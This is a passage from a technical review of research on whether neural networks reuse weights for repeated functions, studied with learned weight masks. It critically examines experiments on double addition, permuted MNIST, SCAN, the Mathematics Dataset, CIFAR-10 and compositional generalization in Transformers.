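Csordás and colleagues doubted that the separation they found was enough to keep later training on one function from overwriting the other. Dietz and Klakow (2024) tested this in *Block-Operations* with a smaller version of the task, using single digits modulo 10. They trained feedforward networks on all additions but only on multiplications of a low digit (0 to 4) and a high digit (5 to 9). Then they swapped the two, training on all multiplications but only on additions of a low and a high digit. After 2,000 more training steps, networks that had been perfect before the swap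 got 35% of the additions left out of the second stage right. This shows that the networks forget easily, but it doesn't show that multiplication overwrote addition, because the second stage also continued to train addition on fewer digit pairs, and that alone could have changed the addition weights.

### Two additions through separate units

The central test of reuse uses a network trained to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100. Each pair of numbers has its own 40 input units and 20 output units. The numbers come from the same range, so a single adder could serve both pairs. The first layer would have to convert either pair to the same form for the adder, and the last layer would have to send the result to the right outputs. Csordás and colleagues expected the network to learn a shared adder, because they assumed that passing numbers along is easier to learn than adding them.

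A feedforward network uses each weight once per pass, so a single adder couldn't add both pairs in one pass. Csordás and colleagues therefore ran the network twice, each time with one pair set to zero. The LSTM applies the same weights at every step and could add one pair after the other. In one version, it received both pairs for six steps and produced its output at the end. In the other, it received the first pair for three steps and produced an output, then did the same with the second pair.

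In all three set-ups, the two masks had few weights in common. They can't share any in the first and last layers, because each task's units have their own weights there, but the overlap was also low in the hidden layers.

Csordás and colleagues used the inverted masks to check that the subnetworks were independent. They first inverted each mask in every layer, then only in the hidden layers. In the second case, they gave the first and last layers a mask trained on both additions together, which keeps the connections both pairs need. The figures are again average accuracies in percent.

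| Network | Layers inverted | Pair 1 weights removed: pair 1 | Pair 1 weights removed: pair 2 | Pair 2 weights removed: pair 1 | Pair 2 weights removed: pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | all | 20 | 94 | 92 | 21 |
| | hidden only | 7 | 62 | 63 | 8 |
| LSTM, both pairs together | all | 2 | 100 | 99 | 2 |
| | hidden only | 16 | 97 | 99 | 16 |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | all | 4 | 96 | 99 | 3 |
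| | hidden only | 25 | 94 | 76 | 42 |

When the mask is inverted in all layers, the low scores on the removed pair are weak evidence about the hidden layers. Removing pair 1's subnetwork also removes its input and output connections, so pair 1 would fail even if both pairs used the same hidden adder. Pair 2 still works, at 94% in the feedforward network and 100% in the first LSTM, which is evidence that the pairs don't depend on a single adder, because removing it would have made both fail.

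The hidden-only rows are a fairer test of the removed pair, because its input and output connections are still there. Its accuracy is still low in most cases, so the hidden layers do contain weights that matter much more to one pair than to the other. But the separation is less clean than the first comparison suggests, since accuracy on the remaining pair in the feedforward network drops from 94% to 62%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The hidden layers lose the same weights in both tests, so the difference must come from the first and last layers. Inverting the mask there leaves pair 2 with every connection that pair 1's mask did not keep, including many that the mask for both additions would drop. The network probably used some of these spare connections to make up for the hidden weights that pair 2 lost.

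The second LSTM also keeps 42% accuracy on pair 2 after losing pair 2's hidden weights, far above the 1% expected from guessing. So in this version the mask missed a good part of what the network can use for pair 2.

### The removed adder that still adds

The third version of the test inverted the hidden layers again but left the first and last layers unmasked. The network got around 90% on both pairs, a result Csordás and colleagues could not explain.

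The weights left in the hidden layers can therefore do the addition they seemed unable to do before, but they need input and output connections that the mask for both additions had removed. This fits the ensemble of adders that Csordás and colleagues suggested. The mask for both additions, trained to keep few weights, would preserve the connections to one subnetwork per pair and cut off the others. Inverting the mask in the hidden layers would then remove the connected subnetwork and leave the disconnected ones in place.

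Other parts of the network can then add pair 1 too, so calling its subnetwork "exclusive" is too strong. The failures in the table show that adding pair 1 requires those hidden weights when the first and last layers are restricted, but not that the intact network would fail without them.

Redundancy also weakens the evidence that pair 2 is independent of pair 1's weights. The network still handles pair 2 after those weights are removed, but it might be using a backup. The intact network could have used pair 1's hidden weights for both pairs, alongside other routes.

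The leftover weights might contain a shared adder, since they handle both pairs. One could test this by training new masks for each pair on the leftover hidden weights and measuring how much the masks overlap, then removing the weights they select and repeating the search. The planted-sharing control makes it unlikely that the original masks differed because each search picked a copy at random. However, the two pairs reach the hidden layers in different forms in the unedited network, so each search could have consistently found the copy that its own pair reaches most easily.

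The experiment does support the narrower claim that the sparsest good solutions for the two additions use largely different hidden weights, even though the two functions are identical. This is strong evidence that the network does not have just a single adder, and weaker evidence that it does not combine private and shared adders.

### Learning scrambled digits in sequence

Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse in a network that learns one task after another. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way for each of 11 tasks. A network that has learned one task needs only a new first layer for the next. If $x$ is the original image, $P$ the matrix that rearranges the pixels and $W$ the old first layer, then a new first layer $WP^{-1}$ gives

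$$(WP^{-1})(Px) = Wx$$

so every later layer receives exactly what it received before and can stay as it is.

Unlike the usual procedure, this experiment trains the weights and the mask together. After each task, Csordás and colleagues froze the weights that the mask had kept, reset the rest to random values, and trained the reset weights and a new mask on the next task. They reset the whole first layer every time so that earlier tasks couldn't block the solution above. They describe the result as an upper bound on how much the network would transfer in an ordinary sequence of tasks.

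Even so, the masks shared few weights with earlier tasks until a layer filled up. The output layer filled up first. It has only 640 weights (64 units feeding into 10 outputs), while the largest hidden layer has 640,000.

To encourage sharing, Csordás and colleagues then initialized the mask with keep probabilities of 0.88 for weights from the previous task and 0.5 or 0.27 for new ones. This increased sharing considerably in the later layers. They point out that this isn't a general solution, because one usually doesn't know in advance which weights a new task should reuse.

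The change also shows how much the result depends on the starting conditions. In this experiment, the mask can only keep or drop an old weight, while gradient descent can also adjust a new one to suit the task. A preference for new weights is therefore partly a consequence of the training procedure, and is weaker evidence of how training on all 11 tasks at once would arrange a network's weights.

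### Is routing the obstacle?

Csordás and colleagues propose that networks fail to reuse functions because routing is hard to learn. They use "routing" to mean carrying data to the part of the network that should process it and the result to where it is needed. In an ordinary network, the same weights have to both route and transform the data, and nothing in training favors keeping the two jobs separate.

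In double addition, let $h_1(x, y)$ be the signal that reaches the hidden layers when the numbers $x$ and $y$ enter as pair 1, and $h_2(x, y)$ the signal when they enter as pair 2. The simplest way to share an adder would be to have

$$h_1(x, y) = h_2(x, y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

The training loss doesn't require reuse. It requires only the right final sum, which two different codes with two different adders produce just as well. Csordás and colleagues built a shared solution in the planted-sharing control, so the architecture allows reuse. Whatever prevents it must therefore lie in which solutions training finds.

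Dietz and Klakow tested this explanation without masks. Their network receives two pairs of digits and must return the sum of one pair modulo 10. In training, the first pair can be any two digits, but the second always combines a low digit with a high one. The test uses the combinations that were missing from the second pair in training. A network that sends both pairs to the same adder should pass, because that adder has already learned every combination from the first pair.

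Feedforward networks of every size tested scored 0%, worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Dietz and Klakow say this is because the training and test answers never overlap once one number is fixed. If the fixed number is 2, for example, the training answers include 7, 8, 9, 0 and 1, while the test answers are 2 to 6. The networks had apparently learned which answers go with which digits in the second pair, and nothing they had learned about the first pair carried over.

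They then tried an architecture with built-in routing. It divides each layer's activity into blocks of equal size and can copy any block to the next layer unchanged. Its average score was 20.5%, and 25 of 240 trained networks reached 100%. In the best configurations, 9 of 12 networks did.

Making routing easier allowed some networks to reuse an adder perfectly, which is good evidence that routing is an obstacle. But easier routing isn't enough, because about 90% of the trials still fell short of a perfect score. The test may also be harder for ordinary networks than it looks. If the digits have separate input units, as in the original task, and one position never receives a high digit in training, the weights from its high-digit units are never trained. An ordinary network then couldn't pass a 7 from that position to any adder, shared or not. A network that copies whole blocks doesn't have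 this problem.

Dietz and Klakow saw a similar difference on images. They cut MNIST digits into four strips, rearranged the strips in eight ways, and left some digits out of the training set for some arrangements. After 250,000 steps, feedforward networks classified 95.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.5% for networks with built-in routing. The successful routing networks tended to put the strips back into a common order in their first layer and then use a single digit recognizer. Csordás and colleagues had hoped to find this kind of solution on scrambled pixels.

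Csordás and colleagues doubt that attention in Transformers solves the problem. Attention determines which positions the network reads from, but it can't route an arbitrary part of one position's activity to a particular subnetwork, which double addition would require. In *The Neural Data Router* (2021), Csordás and two colleagues modified the Transformer so that all layers use the same weights, which makes every operation available at every step. They also added a gate that can copy data unchanged until the step where it is needed. The network did well on three algorithmic tasks that require generalizing to longer problems. This doesn't isolate the effect of routing, because using the same weights in every layer already imposes some reuse.

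### Separate inputs and spare capacity

In the double addition task, the two pairs of numbers enter the network through separate units, which Csordás and colleagues acknowledge biases it against sharing weights from the start. One could object that the result reflects this input arrangement and is little evidence of how networks treat identical functions in general.

This objection has some theoretical support. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed simplified networks with several groups of inputs and several groups of outputs. The networks are linear except for gates, which the experimenter sets to switch on one input group and one output group at a time. The task is the same for every combination, so they could all use one hidden pathway.

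They found that shared pathways tend to dominate because they learn faster. If each of $M$ input groups trains with $K$ output groups, a shared hidden layer learns from all $KM$ combinations, while the weights of each input group learn from only $K$. With ten input groups and ten output groups, shared pathways dominated reliably once training covered about 40% of the combinations. When training covered fewer combinations, the advantage was too small, and the networks did badly on combinations they had not been trained on.

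In double addition, $M = 2$ and $K = 1$, because each pair always goes to its own outputs. By the same counting, a shared hidden layer would learn from two combinations, while a hidden layer used for only one pair would learn from one. The input and output layers would gain nothing from sharing. The task therefore does little to favor a single shared adder, and a richer task might produce more reuse. One could test this by adding more pairs and requiring each sum at several different outputs.

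Saxe and colleagues also found that sharing depends on the size of the initial weights. Networks that started with large random weights solved the training tasks equally well but kept a different internal code for each input group. Repeating the double addition experiment with smaller initial weights would be an easy way to check whether their size affects sharing there too.

These findings don't contradict the routing explanation, because the gates do much of the routing in this model. The findings show that gradient descent can favour reuse when a network doesn't have to learn the routing by itself. Separate outputs don't fully explain the lack of transfer either, because Dietz and Klakow's network doesn't transfer even though it gives both sums through the same output.

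The comparison between the two arithmetic experiments also has a gap. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. But they compared different functions on shared input and output units with the same function on separate units, so both factors changed at once. They did not test a network that adds one pair of numbers and multiplies another, with separate units for each pair. If its hidden layers shared as little as those of the double-addition network, similarity would seem to have no effect. If they shared less, similarity would matter somewhat, even if the location of the inputs and outputs matters more.

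Spare capacity may also explain the lack of sharing. A network with millions of weights has room for many adders, and nothing in ordinary training penalizes a second one. This explanation fits the results from the sequence of scrambled digits, where sharing rose only when layers filled up, and the observation by Csordás and colleagues that networks too small for their task tend to share more.

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, studied the effect of network capacity on a task with 4 inputs and 16 outputs, all of which depend on the same few intermediate results. Three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second are enough to solve it. Wider networks, trained normally, spread the computation over nearly all their units. When Patil and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important units and retrained, and then did the same with individual connections, the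 networks came to rely on a few reused units.

Limiting a network's capacity can thus produce reuse that ordinary training does not. But Patil and colleagues studied a single result that several outputs need, which is easier to share than a single operation on different inputs. They say that a network with a fixed flow of data must relearn an operation for each new set of inputs. Their method also retrains the weights between removals, so it changes the network rather than revealing what was already in it.

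Dietz and Klakow found that their feedforward networks failed at every size they tried, which suggests that capacity is not the whole explanation. However, they did not look for the smallest network that could still solve the task, where the pressure to share would be greatest.

These networks are much smaller than current language models, but very large for their tasks. The feedforward network has over a thousand weights for each of the 10,000 possible additions. A language model has far more weights, but it also has to fit far more functions into them, and the same operation comes up in many more contexts. Both differences could favour reuse. The 2021 experiments show that standard networks don't reliably reuse a function just because the task requires it twice, but the results give little basis for predicting how much a large model would reuse.

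### A navigation network with nearly identical masks

Laux, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern, with almost complete sharing, in *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring*. They trained Q-networks, which estimate how much reward will follow each possible action, to steer a simulated underwater vehicle towards particular species. Each network receives the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, along with context inputs that indicate which species to look for. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units in HoloOcean, an underwater simulator, and two of 32 units in MiniGrid, a simple grid world where the targets are coloured objects.

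Five of the same researchers then trained masks on these networks, as they report in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*. For each target, they minimized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q - Q_{\text{masked}})^2\right] + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(l_i)$$

where $Q$ is the original network's estimate, $Q_{\text{masked}}$ the masked network's, and $l_i$ the mask logit of weight $i$. They then compared which weights the masks kept.

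| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Remaining weights kept for every target | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Remaining weights kept for one target only | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Single-target weights that come from context inputs | 81.25% | 85.46% |

The researchers conclude that the networks make extensive use of shared knowledge and use the context inputs to tell the tasks apart. The overlap is not due to chance, because four unrelated masks that each kept about two thirds of the weights would have only about a fifth of the weights in common.

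The figures are weaker evidence of reuse than they appear, because the masks kept so many weights. The loss requires the masked network to reproduce the original estimates for all actions, but steering well only requires ranking the best action first. The mask can therefore keep a weight that shifts every estimate slightly but doesn't affect what the vehicle does. The researchers argue that the shared weights can't be largely redundant, because the masks would then have dropped them. This argument would be more convincing with a stronger penalty and much sparser masks.

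The context weights are prominent largely because of how the network's inputs are designed. Only one target's context input is on at a time, so the weights from the other targets' inputs can't affect the result, and keeping them in a mask has no benefit. Based on the layer sizes Laux and colleagues give, the HoloOcean network has roughly 23,500 weights. About 230 of them belong to a single target, and around 195 of these come from context inputs. That leaves only 30 or 40 that training could have assigned to either one target or several.

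That number is surprisingly small, given that the network has separate detector inputs for each species, with about 4,000 weights attached to them. If it used only the crab detectors to find crabs, and likewise for the other species, many of those weights should be single-target. So the network either uses every species' detectors for every target or hardly uses the detectors at all.

The behaviour of the HoloOcean network makes the second possibility plausible. The full network had learned a suboptimal policy, and both it and its masked versions performed about equally well on all targets. A network that steers in much the same way for every target would produce nearly identical masks without having learned to reuse anything. MiniGrid is a better test because the masked networks there generally did best on their own target. The mask for blue objects was an exception, but it may not have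 been a fair test, since Laux and colleagues list blue among the colours they held back from training, while the mask study lists it among the trained ones.

The tasks also have the same actions and mostly the same inputs, so one would expect heavy sharing from the 2021 results. The study therefore doesn't overturn the finding that networks largely fail to reuse a function across separate inputs. It reports no inverted masks, but the researchers propose removing context weights from the full network at random. If removing the weights for one species stopped the vehicle from finding that species without affecting its search for the others, this would show that the network uses those weights to tell its tasks apart.

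## Masks trained on part of a dataset

The arithmetic and navigation experiments compare masks for separate tasks, but Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a network reuses weights within a single task. They trained a network on all the data, froze its weights, trained a mask on only some of the data, and tested the masked network on the rest. If the network applies one rule to every example using the same weights, a mask trained on some examples should keep those weights, and the masked network should also get the other examples right. If its accuracy falls sharply, the other examples need weights that the mask removed.

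This design suits tasks whose parts nobody can list in advance, because the experimenter only has to divide the data. But no mask targets a particular step of the rule, so a failure doesn't show which step is missing.

### Commands in new combinations

Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, the dataset of written commands, in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). The commands use 13 words, and the answers are sequences built from six actions: walk, run, look, jump, turn left and turn right. The answer to "jump twice" is JUMP JUMP. A person who has just learned the verb "dax" can immediately understand "dax twice", and Lake and Baroni tested whether recurrent networks could do the same. The networks generalized well when the test commands differed little from the training commands, but failed when they had to recombine words in this way.

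SCAN divides its commands into training and test sets in several ways:

| Split | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | a random sample of all commands | other commands of the same kinds |
| Length | commands with shorter answers | commands with longer answers |
| Add jump | "jump" on its own, and other commands such as "walk" and "walk twice" | commands that combine "jump" with other words, such as "jump twice" |
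| Add turn left | "turn left" on its own, and commands that don't contain it | commands that combine "turn left" with other words |

The two "add primitive" splits test systematicity, the ability to recombine known parts, while the length split tests productivity, the ability to handle longer problems. Csordás (2023) uses these terms in *Systematic Generalization in Connectionist Models* and points out that longer problems may need only a longer chain of familiar operations, with no new combination.

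Csordás and colleagues used a two-layer LSTM and a Transformer, each with an encoder that reads the command and a decoder that produces the actions one at a time. They trained both networks on the simple split, which includes long commands and "jump" in many combinations, and then froze the weights. For each of the other splits, they trained a mask on the training set and ran the masked network on the test set. As a control, they also trained a mask on the full problem.

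The paper reports a large accuracy gap between the control and the masks trained on the split for the turn-left, jump and length splits. It shows the accuracies in a chart without giving the numbers, and its discussion doesn't describe either network or any of the splits as an exception.

The masked networks still did better than networks trained from scratch on the same split, although Csordás and colleagues call the improvement marginal in one sentence and significant in another. If the improvement is real, the masked networks kept something useful that they would not have learned from the split's training set alone. Some weights must then serve both the training and the test commands, so the improvement is evidence of partial reuse.

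To see what the masks had removed, they looked at the LSTM decoder on the jump split. The clearest difference was in the output layer, which computes a score for each action from the decoder's internal state $h$:

$$\text{score}_{\text{JUMP}} = \sum_k v_k h_k$$

The mask had removed almost half of the weights $v_k$ for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to detect many separate patterns that call for JUMP, and that the output layer combines them. In their slides, they label the removed weights "responsible for complex JUMP".

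### Ruling out missing evidence

A network that has met "jump" only in isolation could fail on "jump twice" for two reasons. It may have learned the right procedure for "twice", but represent "jump" too differently from "walk" and "run" for the procedure to work. The training loss wouldn't correct this, because the network already gets the isolated command right. Alternatively, it may have learned no general procedure, only a collection of patterns that indicate when to output each action. An ordinary accuracy test can't separate these explanations. Csordás and colleagues argue that masks can:

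1. The network trained on examples of every kind, so its frozen weights can handle composed "jump" commands and long commands. Missing evidence can't be the reason for a failure.
2. The training set of every split still contains enough information to work out all the rules.
3. If the network applied those rules with shared weights, a mask trained on the split would have to keep them.
4. The masked network fails on the test set, so the mask removed weights that the test commands need.
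5. The network therefore uses separate weights for certain combinations, although the same rules govern them all.

The first step is sound, and the unmasked word embeddings strengthen it because they gave the masked network a representation of "jump" shaped by training on all combinations.

The 2021 paper states that the experiment rules out the first explanation and confirms the second. In 2023, Csordás writes more cautiously that the experiment rules out poor evidence as the *only* problem, and that the learned algorithm is "likely" non-compositional. The later wording is better because the third step of the argument is much less secure than the first.

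### Harder mathematics problems

Csordás and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems in text form that Saxton and colleagues published in 2019. It has 56 tasks, each with easy, medium and hard problems. They chose five that a network could do well without being trivial:

- adding or subtracting two numbers
- solving linear equations with one unknown
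- differentiating polynomials
- sorting numbers
- collecting the terms of a polynomial

Problems can be quite long, such as subtracting −0.7 from 1801791.2422. Csordás and colleagues trained a separate Transformer for each task, partly to save computation and partly to keep the tasks from interfering with one another. They trained each network on all three levels of difficulty, trained its mask on the easy problems, and tested the masked network on hard ones. They compared the result with the unmasked network and with a mask trained on all levels, using five random seeds per task.

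Accuracy on the hard problems fell on every task when the mask was trained only on easy problems. The paper concludes that the hard problems depend on weights that the easy ones don't use, even though both follow the same rules. A chart shows the size of each drop, as with SCAN.

They warn against reading too much into the size. The hard set may contain some problems that are really easy, while the easy set never contains hard ones, so a network that solved no hard problem at all could still score above zero. The correction is simple if the share of easy problems is known. Let that share be $e$, and suppose the masked network gets all the easy problems right. Its accuracy on the whole set is then

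$$A = e + (1-e)\,h$$

where $h$ is its accuracy on the problems that are truly hard. Suppose 30% of the hard set is easy and the mask lowers accuracy from 95% to 60%. On the truly hard problems, accuracy has fallen from about 93% to 43%, which is 50 points instead of 35. The contamination therefore hides part of the drop, and it can't explain why there is one.

### Weights that the examples never use

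A mask trained on part of a dataset can leave out weights that implement a rule, even if the examples contain enough information to infer that rule. Mask training selects weights rather than inferring rules. It keeps a weight if removing it would raise the loss on those examples, and the sparsity penalty removes the rest. Similarly, a program that could add any two numbers would lose its ability to carry if a programmer deleted every line its tests didn't run and none of the tests involved a carry.

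Unused weights disappear from these masks quickly, as they do from the arithmetic masks. On the Mathematics Dataset, the mask learning rates were 0.02 and 0.03, so the logit of an unused weight reaches zero after about 110 or 73 steps, respectively. Mask training lasted 30,000 to 50,000 steps.

Rarely used weights are less likely to be removed than unused ones. For the LSTM on SCAN, the penalty coefficient was about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per weight, and a weight has a stable place in the mask only if it reduces the average loss by at least four times that amount. If removing a weight raised the loss by 0.01 on one example in 10,000, keeping it would reduce the average loss by $10^{-6}$. That is enough in principle, though noise in the gradients could still cause the weight to be removed. The objection mainly concerns weights that the examples never use and weights that other weights can replace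 on those examples.

This objection applies most strongly to the length split and the Mathematics Dataset. Longer inputs occupy positions that short ones never reach, and a network may need particular weights to read those positions or to avoid stopping too early. For example, a network might add numbers digit by digit with one shared procedure but use separate weights to fetch the sixth digit. A mask trained on three-digit numbers would remove those weights, and the network would fail on six-digit numbers even though its adding procedure was intact.

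Slight damage to the network also lowers accuracy more on long answers than on short ones. If an answer counts as correct only when every symbol is right, a masked network that gets each symbol right 99% of the time will get 82% of 20-symbol answers right but only 67% of 40-symbol ones. Accuracy on long answers can therefore fall even if no weight is specific to them.

The jump split is better evidence. Its test commands contain no new words, and its training commands together involve every part of a fully general procedure. "Jump" alone involves linking the word to the action, and "walk twice" involves repeating an action. A loss of accuracy on "jump twice" is therefore harder to blame on unfamiliar kinds of input.

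But even a rule-based network could fail this test. A decoder could, for example, have four memory units, one each for "walk", "run", "look" and "jump". Reading a verb switches on its unit, and a connection from the unit to itself keeps it on. One counter for all four verbs determines how many times the decoder outputs the stored action. For the command "jump" alone, the decoder outputs JUMP immediately and doesn't need to remember it, so the mask can remove the "jump" unit's connection to itself. Given "jump twice", the masked network then outputs JUMP only once, because the action is no longer stored when the second is due. A collection of separate patterns would fail in the same way, but the unmasked network used the same procedure for "twice" with every verb.

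Csordás and colleagues could reasonably reply that this network also lacks reuse, because it has four copies of a memory where one would do. But a separate memory for each verb is a much milder failure than separate weights for "jump twice" and for every other command with "jump". Their conclusion about combinations requires the more severe failure.

The removed output weights are ambiguous for a similar reason. Suppose the scores depend on many units that all indicate the current verb, each with some independent noise. With $n$ units, the signal grows as $n$ and the noise as $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the number of units lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 30%. If the state after the single word "jump" has very little noise, half the weights may be enough for that command, while a longer command needs all of them. The mask would then remove almost half of the JUMP weights from a general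 readout.

All these experiments show at least that the test examples need weights that the examples used to train the mask don't need. Masking in general doesn't explain this, since the control masks came from the same frozen network. On the jump split, the weights missing from the mask must include some that matter for "jump" in combination but are unnecessary for "jump" alone. Whether these weights are specific to particular combinations remains open.

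Adding a few of the missing examples could settle this. A researcher could train the mask on the jump split's training set plus "jump twice", then test it on all other commands that combine "jump" with something. If the network has one procedure for all combinations, and the first mask dropped a connection that its training examples didn't use, a few extra commands should restore accuracy on most of the rest. If the network has separate weights for each combination, accuracy should recover only on "jump twice". The same test would work with a few long commands on the length split, or a few hard problems on the Mathematics Dataset.

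A second control is to run the whole procedure on a network that has been shown to generalize. Csordás's thesis describes changes to the Transformer that greatly improve generalization on several datasets. If a network learns to handle a split's test set from its training set alone, it must have learned something close to the general rule. If a mask trained on the same training set also lowers that network's test accuracy, the drop is not evidence that a network lacks a general rule.

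### Leaving out one class of images

Csordás and colleagues used a related design on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They first trained a control mask on all ten classes. Then they trained ten more masks, each on data with one class removed, and compared the network's mistakes under each mask with its mistakes under the control mask. Each new mask should exclude any weights needed only for the missing class.

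If the data used to train the mask contains no airplanes, the mask can remove every connection to the airplane output, and the network can then never predict "airplane". To avoid this trivial result, the output layer's mask is kept fixed as the one trained on all ten classes. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the earlier layers, which detect the visual features.

Csordás and colleagues tested a simple convolutional network with four convolutional layers and about 390,000 weights, including 2,560 in the output layer. Its accuracy on the class missing from the mask's training data fell by 40 to 60%, depending on the class. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network that classifies 93% of the validation images correctly, the drop reached almost 100%. Accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. It fell by at most about a tenth as much as accuracy on the missing class, and Csordás and colleagues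 suspect that noise from the random masks caused these small drops.

They describe the removed weights as solely responsible for a single class. This was surprising, since image classifiers are thought to rely heavily on features that many classes share. They caution that the result may not hold on much larger datasets unless the network grows too, because a network with less spare capacity has less room for class-specific weights.

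The unexercised-weights objection has little force here, because the experiment is designed to find weights that the network needs for one class but not for the other nine, rather than a general rule for airplanes and birds. The penalty isolates these weights. But stable performance on the other nine classes is weak evidence of separation, because the mask was trained on exactly those classes and any serious damage to them would have raised its loss. A removed weight may also have helped with birds, as long as the network could still recognize birds without it. It is therefore too strong to call the removed weights "solely responsible" for airplanes, even though airplane recognition clearly depends on them more than recognition of the other classes does.

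The training loss could also enlarge the drop, because "airplane" remains one of the ten outputs but is always a wrong answer in data without airplanes. The loss therefore favors removing weights that raise the airplane score on pictures of birds or ships, adding to the effect of the penalty. Some of those weights may detect features that several classes share. The same effect could help explain the missing JUMP weights in SCAN, since JUMP was a wrong answer for every composed command in that mask's data. A simple control would be to exclude the airplane output from the loss while training the mask, then restore it for the test. Removing an equal number of random weights from each layer of the control mask would also show how much of the 40 to 60% is general damage.

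Under the new masks, the network tends to confuse classes that resemble each other. When the weights specific to airplanes are removed, it tends to classify airplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often have a blue background. It also confuses cats and dogs, and removing the features of one improves accuracy on the other. Trucks and cars are closely linked as well. The pattern was similar in the different networks, so Csordás and colleagues suggest that it comes mostly from the data. It would also arise without any special structure in the weights, because once the airplane score drops, the network picks the class with the next-highest score, which is usually a similar one.

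Dropout made the classes more dependent on their own weights. Without dropout, the same simple network was a few percent less accurate overall, and the drop in accuracy on the missing class was about 30 to 40% smaller. Similarly, *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* (Lange et al., 2022), which grouped units instead of masking weights, found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while other forms of regularization had smaller effects.

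This is compatible with the idea that dropout encourages redundant copies. Backups don't soften the loss here because training a mask without airplanes doesn't reward keeping any airplane detector, so the mask removes the backups along with the original. An inverted mask can leave a working copy in place, as may have happened in the double-addition network. Leaving out a class is therefore a better test than inverting a mask when a network contains several copies of the same function.

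### A subnetwork that generalizes better than the whole

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka) investigates whether a network that generalizes badly contains a subnetwork that generalizes well. Csordás and colleagues trained the network on the whole dataset and the mask on part of it. Kumon and Yanaka instead withheld certain sentence structures from the network and then trained the mask on those structures.

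They trained small Transformers from scratch on 80,000 artificial English sentences. One version translated them into Japanese, and another turned them into logical formulas, a task called semantic parsing. In the training set, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". Two generalization sets moved the phrase elsewhere:

- to the indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat"
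- to the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup"

Each generalization set had 30,000 sentences. Kumon and Yanaka trained masks on one part of each set, using the method of Cao and colleagues, and tested the full network and the subnetwork on the other part. They also measured accuracy on test sentences with structures that were in the network's training data. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

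| Task | New structure | Full network, new structure | Subnetwork, new structure | Subnetwork, ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Translation | subject | 0.0 | 57.0 | 96.5 |
| Semantic parsing | indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| Semantic parsing | subject | 0.1 | 12.4 | 98.3 |

The full networks got at least 99.8% of the ordinary sentences right. For indirect objects, removing weights raised accuracy on new sentences to above 90% in both tasks. This is likely because the full network also contains weights that treat the phrase as part of the direct object and interfere with a better solution. A network that fails on new combinations may therefore still contain weights that are useful for them.

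The search may have built part of that ability, since it trained on thousands of examples of the new structure. Kumon and Yanaka rely on Cao and colleagues' finding that masks learn little by themselves, but that finding comes mostly from masks over neurons, and Kumon and Yanaka mask individual weights. However, the same kind of search, with as much data, reached only 12.4% on subjects in semantic parsing, so it can't build just any missing ability. Running the search on an untrained copy of the network would be a more direct control.

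The last column of the table gives evidence about reuse. Each mask was trained only on sentences with the new structure, yet the subnetwork still handled 94 to 100% of the ordinary ones. Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of transfer between parts of the data on SCAN and mostly didn't find it. Density could explain the difference, because these masks kept roughly 50 to 71% of the weights in each layer and may have kept many that the training examples never used. Another possible explanation is that the new sentences use most of the grammar of the ordinary ones.

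Kumon and Yanaka tested whether the subnetwork uses grammatical structure, since a high score doesn't show how it solves the task. They used LEACE, which alters a network's internal activity just enough that no linear classifier can recover a chosen property from it. They erased information about where phrases begin and end, or about which words depend on which, in every layer in turn. If accuracy collapses after this, the network needed the erased information.

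Erasing all the information about phrases reduced the subnetworks' accuracy on new sentences to almost zero. Erasing all the information about dependencies did the same in semantic parsing, but not in translation. General damage to the networks probably didn't cause these drops, because the translation networks could still translate single words almost as well as before. For example, erasing phrase information reduced the indirect-object subnetwork's accuracy on single words from 87.9% to 83.8%.

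The more revealing test erased only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects. A fully compositional solution should need this information to handle "the girl in the room", so Kumon and Yanaka expected accuracy to fall to zero, but it fell much less. They conclude that the subnetwork combines grammatical structure with some non-compositional method. This goes a little beyond the evidence, since the network might still infer the missing relation from the remaining information about word order and other phrases. But the subnetwork clearly doesn't depend entirely on the erased information.

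The subnetworks for subjects behaved differently. Erasing information about phrases describing subjects hurt them almost as much as erasing all phrase information, so their correct answers do seem to follow the grammar. Erasing information about phrases describing *direct objects* improved their accuracy considerably, especially in semantic parsing. They had apparently learned to associate such phrases with direct objects, which lowered their accuracy.

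Kumon and Yanaka also trained masks on copies of the network saved during training. In translation, the accuracy of the indirect-object subnetwork kept rising through all 500 passes over the data, while the full network's accuracy on the new sentences barely improved. When they erased grammatical information, the subnetwork's accuracy stayed mostly level after about 200 passes. They infer that the network learned the non-compositional method early and the grammatical one gradually.

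When Kumon and Yanaka made the training data more varied by adding sentences in which relative clauses modified direct and indirect objects, the full network's accuracy on the indirect-object sentences rose by about 40% in both tasks. The gain was only slight when they erased the information about phrases modifying indirect objects, so most of the original gain came from the grammatical solution.

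## Masks for the parts of a composite rule

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick chose the steps of a rule before looking for their subnetworks. They trained networks on rules that join two conditions, trained a mask for each condition, and tested whether a network could still check one condition after the weights for the other were removed. When Csordás and colleagues split datasets into parts, their masks did not target particular steps of the rule.

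### Four types of image

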